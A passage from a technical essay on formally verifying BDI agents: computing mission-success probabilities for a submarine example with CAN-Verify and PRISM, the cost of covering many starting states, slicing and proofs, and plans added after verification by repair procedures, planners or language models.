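| 3 (as published) | 0 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From (0, 2), a successful low scan leads to (3, 2), which is enough for the submarine to believe it has found the pipe. The minimum success probability is then 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, for a low scan followed by a high survey. The maximum is 0.81 in each of the first three rows, so a developer who looked only at the maximum would miss the difference in the minimum.

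The probability of success also depends on the weights for the thruster. Archibald and colleagues' program file lists a second set of starting beliefs, with `thruster_functional` at (3, 4). With these beliefs the mission plan is not applicable, so the probability of success is 0 under every strategy.

Strong evidence in favour of the thruster can raise the highest probability of success without making the thruster more reliable, because the submarine becomes slower to recognise a failure. If the weights started at (8, 1), a failed medium survey would change them to (8, 6), so the submarine would still believe that the thruster works and would go on to report. A failed low survey would produce a tie at (8, 8) and end the mission. Low would therefore no longer be the best survey depth, and the highest probability of success would rise to 0.9.

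### Whether operators need updated figures

The claim about fixed starting states describes CAN-Verify well. Its input format cannot represent a partly executed intention, so a user cannot directly specify a starting state in which a submarine has finished scanning.

The decisions a BDI agent makes during operation are only part of why its chance of success changes. When the submarine selects the high scan, its best chance of success stays at 0.81. It changes only once the scan is done, to 0.9 if the scan succeeds or 0 if it fails. An updated figure must therefore reflect the results of actions as well as the choice of plans.

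Farrell and colleagues say that people need such figures but give no evidence for this. The submarine example shows how one could be useful. After a failed high scan, the current mission cannot succeed, so an operator might give the submarine the same mission again. The evidence about the pipe is now (0, 4), and a second attempt has a 0.81 chance of success with the best strategy. If the high scan fails again, the evidence becomes (0, 5), and a third attempt cannot succeed at any depth. An operator who knew only the original figure of 0.81 would have no reason to repeat the mission after the first failure or to stop after the second.

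Research on other kinds of robots offers some support. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), people supervised a simulated delivery robot, and those who received the robot's reports of its own confidence completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. This suggests that supervisors can make good use of such figures, but the experiment compared having reports with not having them, so it does not show how much updating them during a task helps.

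Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed argue in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* that an assessment made before a mission can quickly become out of date, for example when debris falls in a search-and-rescue robot's path. Their robot compares its observations with its model's predictions. If an observation is surprising enough, the robot simulates the rest of the task and reports a new level of confidence.

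Conlon and colleagues ran 10 demonstrations in which a cardboard box blocked the robot on its way to a goal. The robot began with high confidence, then reported "very bad confidence" in arriving within 100 seconds. The supervisor took control, drove it around the box and handed control back. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished on its own. The demonstrations had no comparison group, and the researchers say full studies with human participants are still needed.

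### Updating the start by hand

Leaving out the agent's intentions, as in the earlier conference traveller example, can also make a computed probability wrong. Suppose the submarine's high scan has just failed. The analyst enters the new beliefs, including (0, 4) for `pipe_found`, and lists `inspect_pipe` as the pending event because the submarine is still on that mission. CAN-Verify would treat this as a new mission, in which the submarine can scan again. It would calculate the highest probability of success as 0.81, but the correct figure for the current mission is 0.

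The same mistake can go unnoticed if an analyst tests the procedure on a state that follows a successful scan. From (5, 3), the submarine would still believe it had found the pipe even if the unnecessary second scan failed. The check would return 0.9, which happens to be correct.

An analyst can work around the problem by adding an event whose only plan contains the remaining steps, in this case surveying and reporting. This gives the right answer, but the analyst has to edit the program for each new situation and could make mistakes. Farrell and colleagues do not measure how often such errors occur.

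Their point about inefficiency depends on how the analyst repeats the check. Running CAN-Verify again means rebuilding the transition system, which takes most of the time. But if the new state is already in the transition system, the analyst can reuse it. According to PRISM's *Explicit Model Import* page, a model in the basic text format has its starting state specified in the labels file and its transitions in a separate file, so the analyst can move the start by changing a label.

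### The checker may already have the answer

An even stronger objection is that there may be no need to move the start at all. In the formula for *V*(*s*), the value at the start depends on the values at later states, so a checker that computes 0.81 for the submarine must also compute the 0.9 and 0 that follow a high scan.

PRISM often has these values already, and PRISM's *Filters* page explains how a user can retrieve them. The query

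```
filter(state, Pmax=? [ F "mission_success" ], x=57)
```

would return the highest probability of success from state 57. A `print` filter lists the values for many states at once, but it leaves out those where the value is zero. For the submarine, these include every state after a failed scan, which are among the ones an operator most needs to know about. The `printall` filter includes them.

In *Model Checking MC/MDP for Many Initial States*, a question on PRISM's user forum, Cleaveland (2023) wanted to find the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state from each of many starting states. He was running the checker separately for each one and suspected that this repeated a lot of work. Dave Parker replied that if the states are already reachable in the model, a single run can display the values for all of them or save them to a file.

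A developer could therefore compute a table of success probabilities before deployment, and an operator could look them up during the mission. Farrell and colleagues' conclusion does not follow if it means that someone must verify the agent again after every decision. Their own proposal also avoids this by reusing the transition system built before deployment.

However, the table would contain only states reachable from the original start. The submarine receives one mission in this model, so the transition system has no state in which it gets the same mission again after a failed scan. An operator who wants to know whether a second attempt is worthwhile needs a new check. In that case, updating the start by hand is straightforward, because there is no unfinished intention to include.

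The maximum values may also be too high, as with the packing robot. After a successful scan, the table would show 0.9 even for a submarine whose interpreter always surveys at high depth and so has a 0.6 chance of success.

Farrell and colleagues discuss statistical model checking, which estimates a probability by sampling runs instead of exploring them all, so it does not compute a value for every state. It can be fast enough to use during operation, but someone still has to supply the agent's current state as the starting point for the samples.

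### Finding the agent's current state

To look up a value, the operator has to know which state the agent is in, and this requires knowing its intentions as well as its beliefs. Suppose the operator knows only that the submarine believes that it has found the pipe and that its thruster works. The submarine's chance of success is 0.6 if it has selected a high survey but not yet carried it out, and 1 if it has already completed the survey.

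The agent's program can log its beliefs, events and intentions exactly, but someone then has to find the matching state in the model. If an imported model comes without a description of its states, PRISM identifies them only by number, as in the query above. Archibald and colleagues represent states as bigraphs and say that a decoder is needed to translate them back into agent configurations. They want one so that CAN-Verify can present strategies readably, but an operator looking up the current state would need the same link between bigraphs and configurations. The monitor that Farrell and colleagues propose would match observations to the model automatically.

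The log may also fail to reach the operator, especially from under water. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, study the general problem of estimating risk when a monitor cannot observe the state directly. Their example is an aircraft that must decide whether to land while a vehicle may be crossing the runway. Each state has a known risk, but the aircraft has only noisy measurements of the vehicle's position. The monitor calculates how likely each state is, given the measurements so far, and averages the risks, weighted by those probabilities.

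The same calculation works for the submarine. Suppose the operator knows that the submarine has finished a high scan but has not heard the result. The chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81, the same as at the start, because the operator has no new information about the outcome.

Suppose the submarine sends a signal that reports the scan's result correctly 80 percent of the time. If the signal indicates success, the scan succeeded with a probability of 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, and the best chance of completing the mission is about 0.88. If the signal indicates failure, the scan still succeeded with a probability of 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, so the best chance is about 0.62. With a perfect signal, the best chances would be 0.9 and 0, respectively.

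Unknown choices make the estimate harder. If the operator does not know which depth the submarine selected, the best chance of success after the scan could be 0, 0.54 or 0.81, and the model gives no probabilities for these possibilities. Junges and colleagues assume the choices that make the risk highest, which here would mean assuming a low scan and a failed mission. They also show that the usual way of tracking possible states can require exponentially growing memory when a model combines open choices with probabilities, and they give another algorithm that avoids this.

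Even when an operator knows the exact state, the estimated chance of success depends on the probabilities in the model. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* that getting a sufficiently accurate model is a key challenge for this kind of monitoring. They learn a range for each transition probability from simulated runs and report the highest risk consistent with those ranges. If a developer knew only that the submarine's high scan succeeds between 80 and 95 percent of the time, the best chance of success at the start would be between 0.72 and 0.855, and a cautious operator would plan on 0.72.

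## The cost of covering more starting states

A verdict applies only to its own starting state, so a developer who wants to cover every starting state has to check each one. The logic allows this, but the obstacle is the time needed to build the models. That time depends on how the developer organises the work and how much the agent's program branches.

### One run per start, or one first state for all

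CAN-Verify does a separate run for each listed belief base, which Xu and colleagues present as a convenience because the user doesn't have to launch the runs by hand. However, every run builds a new transition system, even when the runs overlap. In their patrol example, a robot that starts on the second floor, which is already clean and inspected, has nothing to do there and goes down to the first. It then reaches a configuration that also occurs when the robot starts on the first floor, so CAN-Verify explores the rest of the patrol twice.

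The definition of an MDP that Archibald and colleagues use allows one starting state, and BigraphER also begins from a single bigraph. This is only a practical restriction, because a developer can cover many starts by adding an artificial first state with a transition to each of them. The checker treats these transitions as one more nondeterministic choice and explores any shared configurations only once. A [F `at_work`] is true at the artificial state exactly when it is true at every start, provided the artificial state lacks `at_work`.

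Checking probabilities from an artificial first state takes more care. The submarine's highest probability of success is 0.81 from the first belief base in its program file and 0 from the second. If an artificial first state leads to both, the query for the highest probability returns 0.81, because it maximises over the starting states as well as the plans. The query for the lowest probability returns 0, but it would also return 0 for the first belief base alone. The developer has to read the highest probability at each of the two states that follow the artificial one to see that the submarine has no chance of success from the second.

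A developer could also try to create the artificial state in CAN itself, without editing the bigraph model. For the commuter, this would mean a new event, `prepare`, with one plan per start. Each plan adds the beliefs for its start and then posts `travelling`. But if the starts include the one with no car and no information about a strike, `travelling` fails there, and CAN's recovery rule makes the agent fall back on another `prepare` plan. That plan may give it a car, and it drives to work. The checker would then report that the commuter always gets to work, although one of the starts fails. To prevent this, the developer can add an initial belief `unprepared`, make every `prepare` plan require it, and have each plan's first action delete it, so that no other `prepare` plan is applicable if `travelling` fails.

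The artificial state saves work only when runs from different starting states reach the same state. The commuter's runs never do, because its beliefs about the car and the strike never change. The combined transition system would therefore be about as large as the separate ones put together, and it would have to fit in memory all at once, whereas separate checks can be spread over several computers.

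### How quickly the models grow

Checking even a single starting state can take hours. When Xu and colleagues added floors to the patrol robot's building, the time to construct the model rose exponentially, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours. They do not consider this a problem in practice, because developers use the tool at design time.

That is a reasonable answer for one start, but the number of possible starts also grows with the number of floors. Two floors have 32 possible starts, and *n* floors have *n* × 4ⁿ, which is 10,485,760 for ten floors. Even at two seconds each, checking them one after another would take about eight months.

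Archibald and colleagues measured the same kind of growth for a drone that surveys wetland after a storm. For each patch of land, the drone takes a photograph, uses image recognition to decide whether the patch is flooded, and reports to its base. As they added patches, the time to build the model rose from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours, while the time to check a property stayed under 0.01 seconds. This growth occurs because the photograph and the report can each have two outcomes, so every patch multiplies the number of possible final belief bases by four, giving more than a million for ten patches. The time per state also rose, probably because larger bigraphs with many similar parts make it harder to find where a rewriting rule applies.

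In a second experiment, they kept two patches and increased the number of possible outcomes for each action. They describe this growth as exponential too, though the number of states rose much more slowly. Judging by the program, the growth is probably slower than exponential. The drone carries out four actions, so *k* outcomes per action give at most *k*⁴ combinations, and doubling *k* multiplies that number by 16. Modelling outcomes in finer detail should therefore add fewer states than adding patches does.

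For the submarine, building the model took 170.10 seconds and checking one property took 0.73 seconds. At that rate, 1,000 separate starts would take about 47 hours, nearly all of it spent on building. A developer would reach 1,000 starts by trying just ten levels of evidence for each of the submarine's three beliefs. (The published measurements also list 211 states and 35 transitions for this model. These cannot both be right, because every state except the first needs a transition leading to it.)

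### Why BDI programs have so many runs

In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculate how many different runs a BDI program can have. They represent the program as a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it and each plan branches into its subgoals. To simplify the count, they assume that every goal has *j* applicable plans, every plan above the bottom layer has *k* subgoals, and the tree has *d* layers of goals.

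If nothing ever fails, the agent only has to pick a plan for each goal it meets, and the number of runs is

*j*^((*k*^*d* − 1)/(*k* − 1))

With two plans per goal, two subgoals per plan and three layers, this is 2⁷ = 128.

Winikoff and Cranefield then let any action fail and let the agent try its remaining plans in any order, as CAN does. Suppose each plan for a goal has *s* successful runs and *f* failed ones. The number of successful runs for the goal is

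Σ *j*!/(*j* − *i*)! × *f*^(*i* − 1) × *s*, summed over *i* from 1 to *j*

Here *i* is the number of plans the agent tries. The first *i* − 1 fail, the last one succeeds, and the fraction counts the possible orders. The goal fails only if all *j* plans fail, which can happen in *j*! × *f*^*j* ways.

For the example with two plans and two subgoals, the calculation starts at the bottom of the tree, where each plan is a single action.

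1. A bottom plan has one successful run and one failed run. Its goal therefore has 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 × 1 = 4 successful runs and 2 × 1² = 2 failed ones.
2. A plan in the next layer has two such goals, with one action before, between and after them. It succeeds in 4² = 16 ways. It fails in 31 ways: 1 in which the first action fails, and (2 + 4) × (1 + 4) = 30 in which a subgoal or a later action fails.
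3. The goal above it has 2 × 16 + 2 × 31 × 16 = 1,024 successful runs and 2 × 31² = 1,922 failed ones.

Another layer brings the total into the trillions.

| Layers of goals | Successful runs if nothing fails | Successful runs with recovery | Failed runs with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 | about 18 trillion |

The three-layer tree contains only 62 actions. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion runs.

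Switching off failure recovery would remove most of these runs, along with much of the reason for using a BDI agent. In a tree with three layers, three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, where each action fails 5 percent of the time, the top goal fails in 72 percent of runs without recovery and 0.81 percent with it. Recovery also makes testing harder because the many possible runs that end in failure become very unlikely to occur in a test.

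Real programs are less regular than these trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a workflow system at the car manufacturer Daimler. The system's tree has 57 goals and 294,912 successful runs without failures. With failure recovery, the number is between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰, depending on whether each plan contains one action or four.

These figures are for testing, where each test follows one run. They overstate the work for a model checker, which stores each configuration once, however many runs lead to it. But they help explain why the models grow so fast. An intention records which backup plans remain, and the belief base records what earlier actions did, so runs with different histories often stay in different configurations. Winikoff and Cranefield thought model checking was promising, but noted that in 2014 it could handle only quite small agent systems.

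Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, repeated the analysis with a weaker standard, which requires the tests to take every branch of the program at least once but not to cover every combination of branches. The tree with 62 actions needs 141 tests. The highest number for the four trees compared is 10,777, for a tree with more than 10¹⁸⁴ runs. Switching off failure recovery makes little difference under this standard.

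A developer can feasibly test every branch, but Winikoff describes this as a minimal requirement. A plan that works when the agent tries it first may not work after another plan has failed halfway and left its effects behind, and a test suite can cover both branches without ever running them in that order.

### Leaving out what the property does not need

Slicing can reduce the computation needed for model checking by removing the parts of a program that cannot affect the property being checked. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues introduced a slicing algorithm for AgentSpeak in *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification*.

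The idea is easy to apply to the submarine, because none of its plans tests the belief `report_sent` and mission success does not depend on whether the message arrives. A developer who wants only the probability of mission success can delete the belief and the different outcomes of reporting. This makes each model smaller and reduces the number of starts. With ten levels of evidence for each belief, the number of starts falls from 1,000 to 100, and the 47 hours fall to less than five even if each model takes as long to build as before.

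However, a slice is valid only for the property it was made for. The submarine's slice cannot be used to calculate the probability that the report arrives, so that calculation needs a different slice and another build. Slicing can also change the meaning of the "next" operator, because removing a step changes which state follows which. CAN-Verify's built-in success test uses this operator.

In the two examples that Bordini and colleagues tried, slicing cut the checking time for a single start by about 25 percent. For the wetland drone, that saving would not offset the checking time added by even one more patch. Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher (2019), in *Slicing Agent Programs for More Efficient Verification*, report significant improvements with a newer technique.

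Slicing can also be combined with other reductions. Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2012), in *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs*, added partial order reduction for agents written in GOAL. When two steps do not affect each other, this method explores one order instead of both. It would still have to explore both orders where the order matters, such as when the dust-and-photo drone's two jobs compete for storage.

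Another approach is state abstraction, which merges states that differ only in details the user considers unimportant. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023) presents a tool that does this from the compact description of the agents, without first building the full model. But the merged model may contain runs that the agent cannot produce, so when a property fails in the merged model, the developer has to check whether the agent can fail that way too.

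### Proving a property for every start

The proofs about the commuter covered many starting states at once, but the commuter's program is very small. In *Assurance of Agent Systems*, Winikoff (2010) proves a liveness property for a robot that clears rubbish from a grid of any size.

The robot knows where the bins are but may not know how much rubbish each square contains. On an unfamiliar square, it measures the rubbish. If it is carrying nothing, it picks up rubbish from its own square or moves to a square that has some or that it has not yet measured. If it is carrying rubbish, it takes it to a bin. To show that it eventually finishes, Winikoff defines a number that measures the remaining work:

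*M* = *h*/2 + Σ *w*(*l*), summed over all squares *l*

Here *h* is the amount the robot is carrying, and *w*(*l*) is the amount it believes is on square *l*. If it has no belief about a square, *w*(*l*) is one more than the largest amount on any square. Each action has a predictable effect:

- Measuring a square lowers *M*, because the result is always smaller than the value for an unknown square.
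- Picking up an amount *t* lowers the sum by *t* and raises *h*/2 by *t*/2, so *M* falls by *t*/2.
- Dropping rubbish in a bin lowers *h*, and therefore *M*.
- Moving leaves *M* unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row.

*M* therefore keeps falling until it reaches 0, when the robot is carrying nothing and believes every square is clean. The argument holds for a grid of any size, wherever the rubbish is, whereas a model checker would need a separate model for each size, and a larger one for a larger grid.

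Winikoff wrote this proof by hand. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of such an argument. Xu and colleagues mention that Jensen used one, Isabelle/HOL, to verify BDI programs. Jensen's work concerns the GOAL language. Winikoff describes earlier work by Alechina and colleagues, who translated small agent programs into a logic with an existing theorem prover. They translated the agent's starting state along with the program, so using a theorem prover removes the dependence on the starting state only if the theorem is stated for all starting states.

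To write a proof, the developer must find an idea, such as the measure *M*, that model checking does not require. If the attempt fails, the developer does not automatically get a counterexample and may not know whether the program is wrong or the proof is just hard to find. Changing a plan can invalidate the proof. Archibald and colleagues add that earlier work with Isabelle/HOL does not adequately represent unreliable actions, so it would not provide figures like the submarine's 0.81.

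### What the proof missed

Winikoff then shows that the proof is wrong for some starting states. If the grid has no bins, the robot picks up rubbish and has nowhere to take it. If the robot believes that a clean square contains rubbish, it goes there and picks up nothing, so *M* stays the same and the robot keeps trying forever. If it believes that a dirty square is clean, it never goes there and stops with the job unfinished.

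A proof assistant would have exposed the first two gaps, because it requires a proof that there is rubbish to pick up before it accepts that picking it up lowers *M*, and a proof that a bin exists before it accepts that the robot can reach one. It would not have exposed the third, because Winikoff had stated the robot's goal in terms of what it believes, and a robot that wrongly believes the grid is clean has reached that goal.

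Winikoff uses the example to argue that verification alone is too narrow. Part of the problem is the specification. "Eventually the grid is clean" can be too strong, because a blocked path may make success impossible, and too weak, because "eventually" sets no time limit. Requiring success only where it is possible does not fully solve this. If a prize is behind one of two doors and the agent may open only one, success is possible and therefore required, but the agent cannot know which door to open.

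Winikoff is also concerned about the people around the system. He cites Donald MacKenzie's study of about 1,100 accidental deaths related to computers up to 1992. Poor interaction between people and computers caused more than 90 percent of the deaths, and software faults caused no more than 3 percent. The data are old and not about BDI agents, so the percentages may not apply to these agents today. The study does show that a program can meet its specification and still be part of a fatal accident.

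Winikoff proposes combining proofs with tests, and one of his tests covers every starting state within a limit. He ran the cleaning robot on a two-by-two grid from 35,840,000 starting states, which varied in the amounts of rubbish, the robot's beliefs about them, its position, load and capacity, and the number of bins. This took just under 44 minutes, or less than a ten-thousandth of a second per state. The errors he found included the infinite loop and the unfinished job. Testing a hundred random starting states revealed only these two types of error, but testing a thousand took less than half a second and revealed every type that the full set had revealed on grids with bins.

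The test is much faster than the submarine's check because it runs the program once from each start and builds no transition system. When several squares contain rubbish, the basic robot picks one at random, and the test follows only that choice. The test could therefore miss a fault that appears only after a different choice, even from a start it covered.

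## Plans created or replaced after the check

A model that leaves open which plan the agent selects from its library includes every option in that library. Some agents also acquire new plans after deployment, from a planner, a repair procedure or a language model. The checker has not explored any path on which the agent carries out such a plan, whatever the starting state, because the model includes only the plans that were in the library at the time of the check.

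### One new plan for a Mars rover

Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher (2019), in *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents*, describe a rover that travels between five waypoints on Mars. Two of its plans, slightly shortened, are:

```
+!mission1 : {B at(waypoint1)} <-
    moveW1W2, collect_soil, moveW2W5, collect_rock;
+!mission2 : {B at(waypoint4)} <-
    moveW4W1, collect_rock, moveW1W2, take_image;
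```

Each movement action's name gives its start and end waypoints. The rover has 12 of these actions, but the two plans use only three.

Suppose the rover must never go to waypoint 3 because the ground there is too soft, and its library contains only these two plans. None of the three movement actions leads to waypoint 3, so if the actions work as described, A [G ¬`at(waypoint3)`] is true from every starting state in which the rover is at another waypoint, whichever missions are pending.

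The rover then acquires one more plan:

```
+!mission1 : {B at(waypoint1)} <-
    moveW1W3, moveW3W2, collect_soil, moveW2W5, collect_rock;
```

From the same starting state, with `mission1` pending at waypoint 1, the rover can now take a path that violates the requirement:

```
Checked library:  1 ──> 2 ──> 5
With new plan:    1 ──> 3 ──> 2 ──> 5
```

The verdict was correct for the original library, and checking more starting states would not have revealed the new path. The verdict does not become valid again when the rover reaches waypoint 5 and has no intentions left. The rover's beliefs may match those in a configuration the checker explored, but it can select the new plan again the next time it receives `mission1` at waypoint 1.

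### Planners that run when no stored plan works

A planner is a program that takes a description of the current state, a goal, and a set of actions with their preconditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the state to the goal. Meneguzzi and de Silva (2013), in *Planning in BDI agents*, explain that agent languages have often avoided planners because a library of stored plans needs less computation. Agents that have a planner can use it when no stored plan has worked, or to make the context condition of a stored plan true.

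The commuter with no car and no information about a strike has no applicable plan. A planner limited to the commuter's three actions could not produce a usable one, because each action has the same precondition as its plan. If the commuter could also call a taxi from home, the planner could produce a new plan, and the commuter would get to work. A change to the library can therefore turn a false verdict true, as well as the reverse.

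If the planner returns a complete plan, the agent can have it checked before acting. But *Implementing BDI Continual Temporal Planning for Robotic Agents* (2023) adds *continual planning* to a BDI architecture, so that a robot can start acting before its plan is complete. The robot plans its immediate actions first and revises the rest as its surroundings and goals change, so there may never be a complete plan to check in advance.

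Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for agents based on language models in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. A plan checked as a whole before execution can be rejected before it causes irreversible effects, but it has to be complete. Checking each action just before execution, or a few steps ahead, works for plans that are still being generated but cannot cover actions that do not exist yet. Checking each next action could stop the rover from entering waypoint 3, but by then it might have spent most of its battery on a route that goes nowhere else.

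### Replacing an action that has stopped working

The rover's new plan comes from a repair procedure by Cardoso and colleagues. In their example, the route from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2 becomes unusable, perhaps because of an obstacle. The procedure then works as follows:

1. It removes `moveW1W2` from the set of available actions and finds every plan that contains it.
2. For each of these plans, it works out what should be true when the rover reaches the faulty action, using the plan's context condition and the effects of the earlier actions.
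3. It asks a planner for a replacement made from the remaining actions.
4. It inserts the replacement into the plan and puts the repaired plan in the library in place of the old one.

The planner replaced `moveW1W2` with `moveW1W3` and `moveW3W2`. Cardoso and colleagues call a replacement rational if it can run whenever the old plan's preconditions hold and still achieves the old plan's postconditions, assuming that only the plan's own actions change the world. The route through waypoint 3 meets this definition because the conditions cover only the start and end of the plan, not where the rover may go in between. The route 1 → 4 → 5 → 2 would also be rational and would avoid waypoint 3, but it takes one more move.

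This procedure assumes that something else has detected the fault. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposes adding a *self-model*, a record of the agent's actions and what each one should achieve. The agent compares the effects it perceives with the expected ones. An action starts as functional, becomes suspect if it fails, and is deprecated after repeated failures. The agent can retry an action after an isolated failure. If the failure persists, the agent first looks for a replacement among its existing actions, then tries to learn a new description of what the failed action now does.

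A later implementation by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, shows how the learning works. A robot patrols waypoints 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an obstacle appears between 0 and 1. The robot logs its most recent actions and how its beliefs changed during each one. Once the failures of `move(0, 1)` reach a set threshold, the robot chooses a new description of the action from the belief changes logged for those failures, giving more weight to recent ones.

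Suppose the log contains four failures. In the first two, the robot ended at waypoint 3, and in the last two it stayed at waypoint 0. The weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so "ends at waypoint 3" scores 1 + 2 = 3 and "no change" scores 3 + 4 = 7. The new description therefore lists no effect for the action. If all four failures had ended at waypoint 3, the description would list waypoint 3 as the result of `move(0, 1)`, and the planner could replace that action with `move(0, 1), move(3, 1)`.

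That repaired plan works only if the first action keeps failing in the same way. If someone removes the obstacle, `move(0, 1)` takes the robot to waypoint 1, but the next action requires it to be at waypoint 3. Stringer and colleagues expect an agent to correct a mistaken description after further failures if it perceives its surroundings accurately.

A test of the repair procedure used a patrol with five waypoints, where `move(0, 1)` had begun to lead to waypoint 2. When each possible extra route had a 10 percent chance of being available, the robot repaired its plan in 3 of 10 runs. At 60 percent or more, it succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs. A run counted as a success if the planner found a repair, and the test did not check whether the repaired plan met a safety requirement.

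### Checking a repaired plan

The 2020 proposal assumes that the developer must verify the agent again after a repair. Stringer and colleagues suggest that the whole system may not always need re-verifying if a newly learned action achieves all or some of what the old one did, but they leave the exact conditions to future work. The rover shows why achieving the same result is not enough to justify skipping full re-verification, since its replacement route also ends at waypoint 2. Stringer and colleagues also warn that their approach may be unsuitable where learning from failure is dangerous, as with autonomous drones, and that a controlled stop would be safer there.

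Cardoso and colleagues plan to run the new check while the agent is inactive. Their rover stays still at night because its solar panels cannot recharge it, which leaves time to repair its plans and run a program model checker. In the implementation paper, Stringer and colleagues add that AJPF may be too slow when an agent needs a repair quickly.

They also outline a way to cover repairs before deployment. The checker would treat each action in a plan as a sequence of up to *l* unspecified actions that could have any outcome. A property that held in this model would still hold after a sufficiently short repair. But the model would be very large, and many of its outcomes could never occur. Programmers might have to add plans for these impossible cases just to make the check succeed.

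This method would also reject the rover's original library, because an unspecified action could end at waypoint 3, making the requirement false even before any repair. The method cannot show that the rover stays away from waypoint 3, but it suits requirements about how the agent responds to its beliefs, such as "whenever the rover believes it is at waypoint 3, it eventually reports this".

### Generating the whole library in advance

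Plans can also be generated automatically before an agent starts. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) presents ATLantis, a tool that writes a complete AgentSpeak library in advance. ATL describes what groups of agents can achieve. The formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ F *p* means that the agents in group *A* have a strategy that eventually makes *p* true, whatever the other agents do.

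In Léveillé's example, two agents have to reach a treasure on a small grid and mine it together. Each may be unsure of its own position and the other's. For every combination of positions that one agent might consider possible, ATLantis uses a model checker to find a strategy and turns it into a plan. Each plan's context condition is the corresponding combination of known and uncertain values.

The grid has four rows and three columns, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 nonempty sets of possible rows and 2³ − 1 = 7 nonempty sets of possible columns. With a row and a column for each of the two agents, there are 15² × 7² = 11,025 combinations, which matches the number of plans that ATLantis generated for one agent. ATLantis took just under five minutes to generate the plans for the game.

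The agent chooses among these 11,025 plans already in its library, so a developer can check the finished agent in the usual way. That check is still worth doing even though a model checker supplied the strategies. If ATLantis finds no strategy for a range of possible positions, it uses one it found for particular positions within that range, if there is one. The resulting plan may not work if the agent is somewhere else.

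The agent also drops its current plan whenever its beliefs change, often after a single action. In the published run, one agent selected a plan whose first action was to move right, although it could not move any further right. Léveillé considers the plan valid because its later actions lead to the treasure. But an agent that keeps switching plans might never reach those later actions. The two agents found the treasure in this run, but they might switch plans endlessly from other starting positions.

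ATLantis also depends on a correct model of a deterministic world. It cannot generate plans for actions or variables that appear only after deployment, so it does not solve the rover's problem when a route unexpectedly closes.

### Plans written by language models

The review by Agiollo and Omicini covers 62 works that use machine learning for planning in BDI agents or agents with a similar structure. In 51 of them, the agent generates plans. Most approaches based on language models produce plans as ordinary text, which is hard to verify without further processing, and only a few use a rigorous symbolic format.

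For example, a language model might generate the instruction "go around the obstacle and continue to the next sampling site" for the rover. A model checker cannot determine whether this is safe until a person or another program translates it into specific actions. The translation might specify the route through waypoint 4 when the rover would go through waypoint 3.

*Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2025) extends AgentSpeak so that a language model can generate plans while the agent runs. Because these plans are written in AgentSpeak, a checker for that language could in principle process them. The developer would still need to run a new check, because even a syntactically valid plan can send the rover to waypoint 3.

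In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, 2026), a language model writes reusable plan templates with postconditions that the agent can verify. Checking these could reveal that a plan has not achieved its purpose. But a postcondition such as "the rover has collected the rock" would be true on either route.

### What a developer can prove in advance

The program that selects among plans may be fixed before the plans exist. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes ETHAN, a BDI agent that receives candidate plans from a planner. Each candidate comes with a list of the ethical principles it affects, and ETHAN ranks the candidates using a fixed policy. Model checking showed that ETHAN selects a plan that violates a principle only if every other available option is worse.

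If ETHAN controlled the rover and had a rule against entering waypoint 3, it would prefer the route through waypoint 4, as long as the planner offered both routes and labelled them correctly. If the planner offered only the route through waypoint 3, ETHAN could select that route without violating the verified property. The proof covers how ETHAN chooses among candidate plans, but not the quality of those plans or the accuracy of their labels.

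Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified the decision-making of a "governor" that predicts the outcomes of a robot's options and removes the less ethical ones. A simple filter for the rover could reject any plan containing an action described as leading to waypoint 3. A developer could prove once that no such plan passes the filter, however the plan was produced, although a filter can reject every candidate. But if an obstacle diverts `moveW1W4` to waypoint 3, as happened to the patrol robot's `move(0, 1)`, a plan containing `moveW1W4` passes the filter and still violates the requirement.

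A third option is to prove that no combination of the permitted actions can violate the requirement. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) uses a planner to search for a plan that achieves the goal but violates the safety property. Any such plan is a counterexample. If the planner searches all the possibilities and finds none, every plan for that goal satisfies the property, but if it runs out of time first, the property remains unproven.

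For the rover, the developer could ask the planner for a route from waypoint 1 to waypoint 5 that passes through waypoint 3. The planner would find 1 → 3 → 2 → 5, which neither of the original plans uses. This would reveal the danger before `moveW1W2` failed. The developer could then remove `moveW1W3` and `moveW2W3`, the only two actions that lead to waypoint 3. The remaining actions could not take the rover there from another waypoint, so the repair procedure would have to use 1 → 4 → 5 → 2.

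The earlier proof that the commuter never believes it is both at home and at work is of this kind, so it also covers any new plan made up only of the commuter's three actions. It would not cover a plan that adds `at_home` directly to the belief base or uses a newly learned action.

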